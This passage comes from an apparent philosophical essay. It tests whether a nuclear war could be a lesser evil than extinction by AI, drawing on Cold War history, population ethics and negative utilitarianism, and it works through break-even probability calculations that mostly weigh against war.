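George Rathjens, a government arms control official, thought Johnson was too relaxed. He pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought Johnson underestimated how much an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs.

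President Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964 they would rather let China's nuclear test go ahead than attack without provocation. The president was facing an election, had no Soviet support and did not want a war with China. The test took place on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were startled to find that it used enriched uranium, so the worry about gaps in their intelligence was justified.

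China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not used them. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. Burr and Richelson suggest that the bomb may have sped up this reconciliation. But the fear that other Asian countries would follow China was partly right. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998.

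This case differs from Russell's because officials were discussing limited strikes, not a large nuclear war. It is still a useful check on preventive reasoning, because Kennedy treated a Chinese bomb as intolerable and his successors accepted it within a few years.

### Whether tyranny could be worse than war

During the Cold War, many people saw communist rule itself as the outcome to avoid. "Better dead than red" became popular in the United States in the 1950s. Its first known use in English was a joke in 1930, when *The Nation*, an American magazine, suggested it as an epitaph for workers who starved while their employer made them pray. The reverse slogan, "better red than dead", spread among supporters of nuclear disarmament. People often credit it to Russell, but he attributed it to peace campaigners in West Germany.

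Russell did agree with it by 1958. He wrote that if the only choices left were communist domination or human extinction, domination was "the lesser of two evils". Ten years earlier he had called submission to the Soviet Union unthinkable. His values may have changed less than this suggests, because in 1948 he was comparing submission with a war that he thought the West would survive and win. By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and he thought a war might kill everyone. The Spectator (1996) notes that Russell was far from alone in changing his mind, and that Winston Churchill may have reached a similar view by 1955.

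The philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist who had become a fierce opponent of communism, argued with Russell in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Hook held that survival is not worth any price, since a person who will do anything to stay alive will also betray anyone. His stronger, practical argument was that if Soviet leaders knew the West would surrender rather than fight, they could demand whatever they wanted, and that a West visibly willing to fight would probably keep both its freedom and the peace.

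The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lived under the Nazis with a Jewish wife, took the dangers of nuclear war and total rule equally seriously. By total rule he meant a state that tries to control every part of a person's life, including thought. In *The Future of Mankind*, published in German in 1958, he argued that the bomb threatens life itself, while total rule threatens everything that makes life worth living. He would not accept that survival must always come first, but he did not call for a war. He hoped that people would change morally and politically before they had to choose between the two.

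People can easily underestimate tyranny. In 1937 the French pacifist Jean Giono asked what the worst result of a German invasion could be, and said that he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. Germany invaded three years later, and the occupiers and their French collaborators deported about 75,000 Jews, nearly all of whom the Nazis murdered. Life under communism, the alternative to death in the slogan "better red than dead", could also mean much worse than discomfort. Communist governments killed tens of millions of people, many of them in famines.

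Still, the domination version has serious problems. The slogan makes sense as a choice about one's own life, but a nuclear war would also kill children, people in neutral countries and the people already living under the tyranny. Many of them would have chosen to live. Russell's main point was that a tyranny, unlike extinction, might improve or end. Events in Europe support him, since Communist rule in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia ended in 1989, almost without bloodshed, after about forty years.

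That evidence applies less well to a tyranny that uses advanced AI. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and informers, who could refuse orders, and the dictators eventually died. A government with machines that obeyed its orders might not depend on people in the same way. So a person can accept that communist rule was not permanent and still fear that a future tyranny could last forever. To argue that nuclear war would be the lesser evil, they would need to explain what would make the tyranny last and why the war would leave people freer.

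Russell's 1958 comparison also doesn't settle every form of the question, because it sets domination against extinction, and present estimates suggest that a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who wouldn't accept extinction to preserve freedom might still prefer a war with survivors to permanent totalitarian rule. Hook and Jaspers are right that this is a real question of value, although neither gave a good reason to start a war.

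### Kahn's degrees of catastrophe

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, thought people were wrong to treat every nuclear war as the end of the world. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* he gave rough figures for what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

| Deaths in the United States | Time for the economy to recover |
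|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

The country then had about 180 million people, so in the last row almost nine in ten die. Below the table, Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought they would not, because although life would be harder and sadder, most survivors and their descendants could still live normal and happy lives. He concluded that governments should prepare, since shelters and stockpiles that reduced the deaths from 40 million to 20 million would be enormously valuable.

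Kahn's basic point, that it is a mistake to stop counting once a disaster becomes unimaginable, is correct. His figures are much less reliable. His recovery times depend on the assumption that the less damaged parts of the country could rebuild the rest. He was also writing two decades before scientists described nuclear winter, so he did not allow for the famine it could cause.

The moral objection was that Kahn's method made mass killing look manageable. James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American* in 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Leaders who see a table row for 20 million deaths and ten years of recovery may begin to find that outcome acceptable. A rival might also take large-scale civil defence as a sign that the country was preparing to attack. Kahn replied that refusing to think about nuclear war would not prevent one, and that leaders needed to know the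 consequences of their choices.

Both sides were partly right. People have to compare disasters to reduce the harm they do, and doing so doesn't commit anyone to causing one. But Kahn's table compares nuclear wars only with each other, so it can't show that any of them would be better than an outcome other than nuclear war. Extending his method to the lesser-evil claim would also require dividing the feared alternative into degrees. "AI catastrophe" could mean a costly accident, a permanent loss of human control or the death of everyone, and a war that looks better than everyone dying could still be far worse than a costly accident.

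### What the failed forecasts prove

People who opposed nuclear weapons also made overconfident forecasts. In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that, unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Governments did agree to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but the American and Soviet arsenals together kept growing until the 1980s. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

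Snow and Russell were both too sure of disaster, but they recommended very different responses. Snow wanted arms control, which is worth having even if the forecast behind it is too gloomy. In his letter to Marseille, Russell accepted a war that, by his own estimate, would have ruined Western Europe. The disaster it was meant to prevent did not happen, even though the war was never fought.

A little arithmetic shows how much the long peace proves. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since the Soviet test of 1949. If that chance is *p*, the probability of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war is:

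*(1 − p)⁷⁷*

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one over the whole period would have been about 3 in 10,000. At an annual risk of 5%, the chance would have been about 2%, and at 1% it would have been 46%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain within a decade. It is hardly any evidence against a risk of 1% a year, even though that risk would have made a nuclear war slightly more likely than not over the whole period.

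Luck may have helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If either incident had led to war, Russell's preference for a smaller war in the 1940s would look much more reasonable today.

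The cases are also few, and most come from a single rivalry, so they are not independent tests. People tend to remember them because the forecasts failed so clearly. Russell was thinking of a warning that had been right, the one about Hitler. He had supported concessions in the 1930s, came to see this as a mistake, and feared the West would repeat it with Stalin.

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any such forecast that people can look back on must therefore have been wrong, whether the danger was large or small. A long list of failed predictions of doom can show that people often exaggerate, but not that extinction is impossible.

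AI also differs from the Soviet Union in that the threat of retaliation could restrain Soviet leaders, who wanted to stay alive. A misaligned superintelligence might have nothing comparable to lose, or might act only when nobody could retaliate. Waiting forty years for it to mellow could be hopeless. But no government wants its own AI to kill its people, so rival governments that agreed about the danger would have a stronger shared interest in stopping such an AI than the superpowers had in disarming.

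The Cold War cases do not refute a warning about AI, but they are a good reason to distrust arguments that the world has only two options. Russell and von Neumann knew a great deal about their subjects, yet both gave too little weight to a long, tense peace, even though Russell had included a version of it in his list of possible outcomes. Anyone who now says that the world must choose between nuclear war and extinction by AI should give better evidence than Russell had in 1948 that every other outcome is too unlikely to matter.

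## Deciding what makes one outcome worse than another

People can agree on how many deaths a war would cause and how well the survivors would recover, and still rank the outcomes differently. They may disagree about whose lives count, or about whether happiness can make up for suffering.

### The last one per cent

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, since the first war already kills nearly everyone, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

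His reason is the length of the future. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole span were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take up less than half a second. Extinction would remove the rest of the day, which the surviving 1% could still have. Matthew Rendall cites an estimate that the second war would be something like a million times worse than the first.

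Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, would regret the vast amount of happiness lost. Other people care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these probably lie ahead. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who add a further reason, that humanity has value apart from the welfare of future people. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy, but they agree less about why.

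Parfit's argument is probably the best philosophical support for the AI version of the lesser-evil claim, since it implies that even a war that killed 99% of people would be far less bad than extinction, provided that the survivors recovered. But it also makes nuclear war more alarming, because any chance that the war caused extinction would put humanity's whole future at risk.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

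Parfit's argument won't persuade someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If 8 billion people are alive, the first of Parfit's wars would kill 7.92 billion of them, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. The difference between the two wars is then only one ninety-ninth of the difference between peace and the first war.

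Extinction would still be a disaster on these views. The post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that most of us would consider the premature deaths of everyone alive, 7.6 billion people when it was written, a considerable harm. But on these views it also matters a great deal when the extinction would happen.

Suppose that everyone alive would otherwise live another 40 years, and that a war today would kill 60% of them but stop AI from killing everyone later. People would lose an average of 24 years of life in the war (0.60 × 40). If AI would otherwise kill everyone in 10 years, they would lose 30 years each without the war, so the war would be the smaller loss. If extinction were 25 years away, they would lose only 15, and the war would be the greater loss. This calculation leaves out the survivors' hardship and any children born before the extinction,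 and it assumes that the war would prevent the extinction. Still, someone who counts only people alive now could rank the war as the worse outcome even if they were certain that AI would otherwise eventually kill everyone.

Person-affecting views have trouble accounting for the hardship of people born after a war, though. A war would change who met whom and when they had children, so nearly everyone born afterwards would owe their existence to it. If their lives were hard but worth living, the war would not have made them worse off, and a strict person-affecting view would give their hardship no weight. In a later talk, Parfit discussed a cheap policy that would greatly lower the quality of life of future people and kill many of them. He thought such a policy could clearly be wrong even though those people would not have existed without it.

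Someone can agree with him about that and still doubt that it is bad if happy people never exist. They would then count future misery but not future happiness, which leads towards the suffering version of the claim.

### The case that suffering comes first

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that governments should aim for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. He thought that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, and that we have no similar obligation to make a contented person happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another person's pain. Many people would agree that torturing a stranger to improve other people's holidays is wrong, no matter how many holidays it would improve.

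Negative utilitarianism turns this priority into a complete moral theory, in which the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. The best-known objection comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the theory would require the ruler to use it. Smart thought we would rightly call this wicked. Popper later replied that he had meant the priority only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside two others about tolerance and resisting tyranny.

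David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. We may be glad that no one is suffering on Mars, but we don't grieve for the happy Martians who never lived. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over any life that contains some pain, and no disadvantage. Critics reply that if the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit, the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to miss it.

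Benatar also thinks that most people badly overestimate how good their lives are. But he distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, and he regards death as a further harm to people who already exist. He would like humanity to die out by no longer having children. His argument therefore gives no support to a war that kills billions.

Roger Crisp, in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), asks whether someone should deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth. The impact would be bad for many people, but it would be good for someone dying in agony that drugs could no longer control. To weigh the whole future, Crisp borrows a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to imagine having to live through every pleasure and pain that anyone will feel if the asteroid misses. Crisp says he would not be eager to do so.

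In a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, he rests the argument on a single hour of torture by electric shock. He thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure, friendship or art could make up for that hour. The future will almost certainly contain many such hours, so it would be reasonable to think it worse than no future. Most people have never been tortured and may underestimate how bad it is. Even people who have suffered terribly can forget. Harriet Martineau, a Victorian writer with an agonising tumour, wrote that she could not hold her pains in memory once they had gone.

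Crisp concludes only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or being undecided, and he says he is not claiming that extinction would be good.

### Futures worse than extinction

A person doesn't have to be a negative utilitarian to think some futures would be worse than extinction. A classical utilitarian would also prefer an empty world to a long future in which suffering outweighed happiness.

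Permanent tyranny is not necessarily worse than extinction. Suppose that 100 billion more people will live, and that each life is worth 10 units in a free world and 1 unit under a dull, restrictive tyranny. The tyranny destroys 90% of the future's value, which makes it an existential catastrophe, but extinction destroys all of it. On this measure, tyranny is worse than extinction only if it is cruel enough to push the value of the average life below zero. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* counts survival in irrecoverably dire circumstances as a disaster on the same scale as extinction, but that doesn't mean such survival is always worse.

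Someone who cares most about freedom or moral progress might use a different measure and find even the dull tyranny intolerable. But as McMahan (1986) argues, the Cold War question of whether it is better to be "red or dead" is too narrow, chiefly because it ignores what a nuclear war would do to future generations.

The other main example is a future with suffering on a vast scale. Researchers call the risk of such a future an s-risk, short for suffering risk. If people or their machines settled other planets, there could be far more conscious beings than there are now, and they might have no way to escape. This suffering could happen without anyone intending it. People invented factory farming to satisfy their taste for meat, not to make animals suffer, and future people might treat conscious machines with the same indifference.

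This possibility also complicates the AI version of the claim. An AI that killed everyone might go on to create other conscious beings while pursuing its goals. If they suffered, the outcome might be much worse than extinction alone. If they were happy, a classical utilitarian might consider it much better, and some philosophers have written warmly about happier beings one day taking our place. Most people who warn about AI make the further assumption that the world it left behind would have little or no value, which may well be right.

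### Ord and Knutsson on negative utilitarianism

The best-known case against the theory is an essay from 2013 by Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He separates four forms of the theory and finds a problem with each:

| Form | How much happiness counts | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Not at all | It would not matter if a joyful world lost nearly all its joy |
| Lexical | Only to break ties | It would be right to give up all that joy to prevent one pinprick |
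| Lexical threshold | It can outweigh mild suffering but not the worst | At some point a tiny increase in suffering must become infinitely worse |
| Weak | Less than suffering | It can be wrong to let people make choices that improve their own lives |

The objection to the threshold form applies most directly to Crisp's hour of torture. It starts from a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only a finite number of times worse than the next, agony is only a finite number of times worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so some much larger amount must outweigh agony.

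Crisp replies that nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, yet we know that some men are bald. Similarly, we can know that torture is agonising and that a sore fingernail is not, even if we don't know where agony begins. This reply makes the threshold view easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why the small step into agony should matter infinitely more than the step before it.

Ord's argument also proves less than it may seem to. If there were 100 steps and each pain were twice as bad as the next, agony would be about 10³⁰ times as bad as a pinprick. A person who accepted that finite number could still think that no future we are likely to get would contain enough happiness to outweigh the agony.

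Ord thinks his strongest argument applies to all four forms. Suppose everyone would like to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. People make bargains like this when they train for a race or sit through a film while hungry. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the bargain scores 10 − 50 = −40, so it is wrong under the theory even though it leaves everyone better off. This is a serious problem for the theory when the same person gets both the pain and the benefit, but less so in the cases that worried Popper, since a torture victim gets nothing in return for the pain.

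Ord also claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists several academics who have endorsed it or something close to it. Others have tried to repair the theory, including Häyry (2023), whose *Exit Duty Generator* bases it on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that it doesn't imply a duty to end all sentient life.

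Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends negative utilitarianism against Smart's objection by arguing that a similar objection applies to classical utilitarianism. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings. Total happiness would rise, so classical utilitarianism would imply that this is right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise. Knutsson finds that more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised an objection like Smart's against his own theory in 1955.

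Knutsson's comparison seems fair. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, even Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the usual objections have counterparts for classical utilitarianism. But this shows only that Smart's example is a poor reason to prefer one theory to the other. A reader who thinks both rulers would be murderers may reasonably conclude that neither theory is a complete guide to right and wrong.

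### Whether to expect a good future

For anyone who gives happiness real weight, whether extinction would be bad depends partly on what the future is likely to contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the most thorough case for optimism. They first consider a future in which people spread today's world to other planets, and they can't tell whether it would be good because that depends on how much animals count. Their model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

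Their main argument is that our descendants may value what we would value after careful thought, or things we consider neutral, but are very unlikely to value things we consider bad. So if they are powerful enough to get what they want, the future should on average be better than nothing.

This is a good reason to doubt that the future will be mostly misery, but it is weaker when powerful people pursue a harmless goal without caring who suffers for it. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a reply by Konstantin Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, argues that preventing extinction could be harmful on average. Neither side can rule out the other's view, since both are guessing about beings who may live millions of years from now.

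Another argument for survival doesn't depend on optimism about the future. Extinction is irreversible, but if people survive and later find that things are going badly, they can still change course. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is small, even though it would help their case. The worst futures are likely to have indifferent or malicious people in charge, who would not choose to stop. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy thesis, makes the same criticism.

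Suppose a good future is worth 10, a bad one is worth −12, and they are equally likely. The average is −1. If people always recognised a bad future and stopped it, the average would rise to 5. If they managed this only one time in ten, it would be −0.4. Under these assumptions, the chance to change course helps a little but isn't enough to make survival worthwhile. It would help more if today's institutions could make it harder for indifferent or malicious people to take charge.

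### Why pessimists should oppose a nuclear war

Someone could accept everything that Benatar, Crisp and Smart's opponents say about value and still have no reason to favour a nuclear war. Smart's weapon and Crisp's asteroid kill everyone at once, and the asteroid also prevents life from evolving again. A nuclear war could kill billions of people over months through burns, radiation sickness and hunger. Anyone who gives priority to preventing agony should find that especially terrible.

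The war would also probably leave survivors, as Knutsson accepts despite his sympathy for negative utilitarianism. He doubts that even human extinction would end suffering. Wild animals would have more room to multiply and no people to help them. Another intelligent species might eventually evolve and spread into space, with unknown results.

A determined pessimist might reply that the future is so long and so bad that even a small chance of ending it would justify the war. But a long future also increases the harm done if the war makes things worse for the survivors. Let *B* stand for the total badness of the future, and take again the illustrative 1% chance that the war kills everyone. On average, it removes 1% of *B*. In the other 99% of cases people survive, and the war makes their future worse by some fraction *w*. The harm equals the benefit when:

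*0.99 × w × B = 0.01 × B, so w ≈ 0.01*

If the war made the survivors' future more than about 1% worse, it would increase expected suffering, even before counting the agony of the war itself.

Survivors of a nuclear war would probably be fearful and divided by rivalry, which makes it doubtful that they would build the gentler world a pessimist might hope for. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, argues that we should expect global catastrophes short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work also prevents these catastrophes. On this argument, both pessimists and optimists have reason to see nuclear war as bad.

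Researchers who give priority to suffering generally argue against trying to increase the risk of extinction. Any such attempt could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, and would discredit their efforts to reduce suffering. It would also require enormous confidence in a view of value that most people reject. Knutsson points out that both negative and classical utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who have other values, because compromise makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals. In a later essay, he describes the basics of his own moral view as reducing severe suffering and behaving well.

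## Putting the numbers together

The main estimates for the AI version of the lesser-evil claim fit into one short calculation. The inputs below are illustrative, not measured, and varying them shows how much the answer depends on them.

### The break-even formula

Let humanity's long-run future be worth 1 if there is no war and AI doesn't cause extinction, and 0 if AI kills everyone. The calculation then needs three inputs:

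- *p* is the chance that AI causes extinction if there is no war.
- *d* is the proportion by which the war lowers that chance. If *d* is 0.5, the war halves it.
- *a* is the share of long-run value that survives the war, averaged over everything the war might lead to.

Without the war, the expected value is the chance of avoiding extinction. With it, the chance of extinction by AI falls to *p*(1 − *d*), but the future that remains is worth only *a*:

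*Without war: 1 − p*

*With war: a(1 − p(1 − d))*

The war ranks higher when the second line is larger than the first. Multiplying out and rearranging gives:

*a·p·d > (1 − a)(1 − p)*

*p/(1 − p) > (1 − a)/(a·d)*

The left side of the upper line is what the war saves in cases where AI would have killed everyone, and the right side is what the war destroys in cases where AI would not have. The lower line turns this into a break-even probability, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of extinction.

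Suppose that 90% of long-run value survives the war and that the war halves the risk from AI. The right side is 0.1 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.22, so *p* must be above 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or 18%. Other inputs give very different thresholds:

| Share of long-run value that survives (*a*) | War halves the risk (*d* = 0.5) | War cuts it by a tenth (*d* = 0.1) | War cuts it by a hundredth (*d* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
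| 0.99 | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

If *d* is zero, no value of *p* makes the war the lesser evil, because the war does damage and prevents nothing. The same is true if the war makes dangerous AI more likely. Even if the war removed the whole risk, *p* would still have to be above 1 − *a*. Someone who thinks a war would destroy 30% of the future's value would therefore have to put the chance of extinction above 30% to consider the war the lesser evil.

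If *p* is exactly 100%, the war ranks higher whenever *a* and *d* are above zero, so the formula confirms the claim in its conditional form. But the median estimates of 3% to 10% from AI experts and researchers exceed the threshold only in the top row, where the war destroys 1% of the future. MIRI's figure of 90% exceeds most of the thresholds.

Small losses also compound within *a*. Suppose at least some people survive the war with 98% probability, the survivors rebuild with 90% probability, and the rebuilt world is 95% as good as the one it replaced. Then *a* is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.84. If *d* is 0.1, the break-even probability is 66%.

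### Choosing the inputs separately

The values of *a* and *d* have to describe the same war. A war that mostly spared cities might leave *a* at 0.99 and barely affect AI development, so that *d* is 0.01. The threshold is then 50%. A war that ruined industry across three continents might halve both the risk from AI and the value of the future, which gives a threshold of 67%. Combining the more hopeful values, *a* from the first war and *d* from the second, gives a threshold of 2%, but a war with both values probably could not happen.

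Using averages can cause the same mistake. If the two wars are equally likely, the average of *a* is 0.745 and the average of *d* is 0.255. Putting those into the formula gives a threshold of 57%, but the correct threshold is 66%. The formula requires the average of *a* × *d*, which is smaller than the product of the two averages because the war that does more to stop AI also does more damage.

### Adding a peaceful option

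So far the war has competed only with doing nothing. Suppose that a peaceful measure, such as a treaty, would lower the risk by a proportion *g*, and that *g* is at least as large as *d*. Since *a* is less than 1:

*1 − p(1 − g) ≥ 1 − p(1 − d) > a(1 − p(1 − d))*

The first expression is the value with the treaty, and the last is the value with the war. The war therefore never ranks higher than the treaty, whatever the chance of extinction, even 99%.

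The treaty can win with less. Comparing the two options directly, the war ranks higher only if:

*p(a·d − g) > (1 − a)(1 − p)*

This is impossible once *g* reaches *a* × *d*. If the war would leave 90% of the future's value and cut the risk by 10%, the treaty has to cut the risk by only 9%. A treaty with a 10% chance of coming into force would do that if it then removed 90% of the risk.

A weak treaty makes much less difference if the war would halve the risk. With *a* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, the same treaty raises the break-even probability only from 18% to 22%. To resist this argument, a defender of the claim would have to believe that peaceful efforts are nearly hopeless and that a war would be highly effective. Those beliefs fit together awkwardly, because the survivors would also have to cooperate to keep the risk low.

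One assumption in the proof is that the treaty does no harm. A long ban on advanced AI could do considerable harm, for example by delaying medical treatments for decades. But the proof still holds as long as the treaty preserves at least as much of the future's value as the war does, and few people would argue that a treaty would do more lasting damage than a nuclear war.

### Counting only people now alive

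For someone who counts only people alive today, the same formula works with a different meaning for *a*, which becomes the share of them who survive the war. If the war kills 60% and the survivors then face the reduced risk from AI, *a* is 0.4:

- If the war halves the risk, the odds must be above 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, so *p* must be above 75%.
- If the war cuts the risk by a tenth, the odds must be above 0.6 ÷ 0.04 = 15, so *p* must be above 94%.

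Even if a war made AI perfectly safe, *p* would have to be above 60%, because the war kills 60% of people for certain. This version leaves out when the deaths happen, which can matter a lot if extinction by AI is decades away.

These thresholds are mostly higher than those for long-run value, because billions of deaths count for very little in the long-run calculation unless they damage what comes afterwards. Whether or not this is the right way to value lives, it makes the long-run version of the claim much easier to satisfy. The difference may seem odd, since people who give weight to the distant future are usually the ones who fear extinction most.

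With a world population of about 8 billion, a war that halved the risk from AI would have a threshold of 2.5% at the low end of the earlier range of deaths (about 100 million) and 93% at the high end (about 7 billion).

Most public argument is about *p*, but *p* often doesn't determine which outcome ranks higher. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 30% and expect 90% of long-run value to survive the war will still rank the outcomes differently if one thinks the war would halve the risk and the other thinks it would cut it by a tenth. Nobody can measure *a* or *d*, because no such war has happened. A confident ranking of the war above the alternative, or a precise threshold for it, mostly reflects assumptions about *a* and *d*.

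### If every century is dangerous

People who think great sacrifices are justified to prevent extinction usually point to the length of the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this argument gets weaker if humanity faces a high risk in every century.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of getting through two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of getting through three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on. The future is therefore worth:

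*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and change nothing later. This adds *f* × *r* to the chance of surviving the century. Survival is worth this century plus the future that follows it, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is:

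*f·r × v/r = f·v*

The result does not depend on the level of risk, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing all of it is worth one century.

Thorstad tries several changes that might restore the larger figure. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If value grows much faster, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about 0.56 of a century. In all of these versions, the gain would be far larger if the risk were low to begin with.

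To see what this means for a war, take a risk of 20% a century and a war that halves it for this century only. Be generous to the war, and suppose that it destroys 60% of this century's value but does no lasting harm:

*Without war: 0.8 × (1v + 4v) = 4v*

*With war: 0.9 × (0.4v + 4v) = 3.96v*

The war comes out slightly worse, even assuming it works and the world recovers completely. Someone who expects every century to be this dangerous can't justify the war by appealing to millions of future generations, because by their own figures nearly all of them will never exist.

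### If the danger will pass

The obvious reply is that the danger won't last. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils" after inventing powerful technology and then become much safer. If the risk in the example falls to 0.1% after this century, survival is worth nearly a thousand centuries, and the result changes completely:

*Without war: 0.8 × (1v + 999v) = 800v*

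*With war: 0.9 × (0.4v + 999v) ≈ 899v*

So the same present risk can make the war look slightly bad or enormously good, depending on what someone expects after 2100. But the second result is fragile because it still assumes the war does no lasting harm. If the war permanently lowered the value of later centuries by more than about 11%, its advantage would disappear.

The dangerous period also has to be short. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during that period and eventually drops to 0.1%. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost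 certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He finds the usual reasons for expecting a drop unconvincing. Governments might become wiser and more united, but uniting countries that each hold over 5% of the world's population would make everyone's safety at most twenty times as important to them, which he thinks is far less than the argument needs. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it is hard to imagine a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth but couldn't reach Mars.

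Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the most important reply here, that an aligned superintelligence might itself end the danger. This is probably the best answer that someone pessimistic about the present can give. But a war would also delay that help. If the other dangers carried a 10% risk of extinction per century, each century of rebuilding would reduce *a* by a tenth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will last a billion years or that it won't. This uncertainty has a large effect on the sum. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. The future beyond this century is then worth about 103 centuries on average (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 999). Halving this century's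 risk is worth about 10 centuries instead of half of one, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

This seems a fair criticism of anyone who treats a constant high risk as settled. But it also shows how easily a small chance of a very long future can dominate a calculation. If the imagined future lasted a million centuries, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would add another 100 centuries to the value of halving the risk.

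### Tiny chances of vast value

How far to follow such reasoning is an unsolved problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

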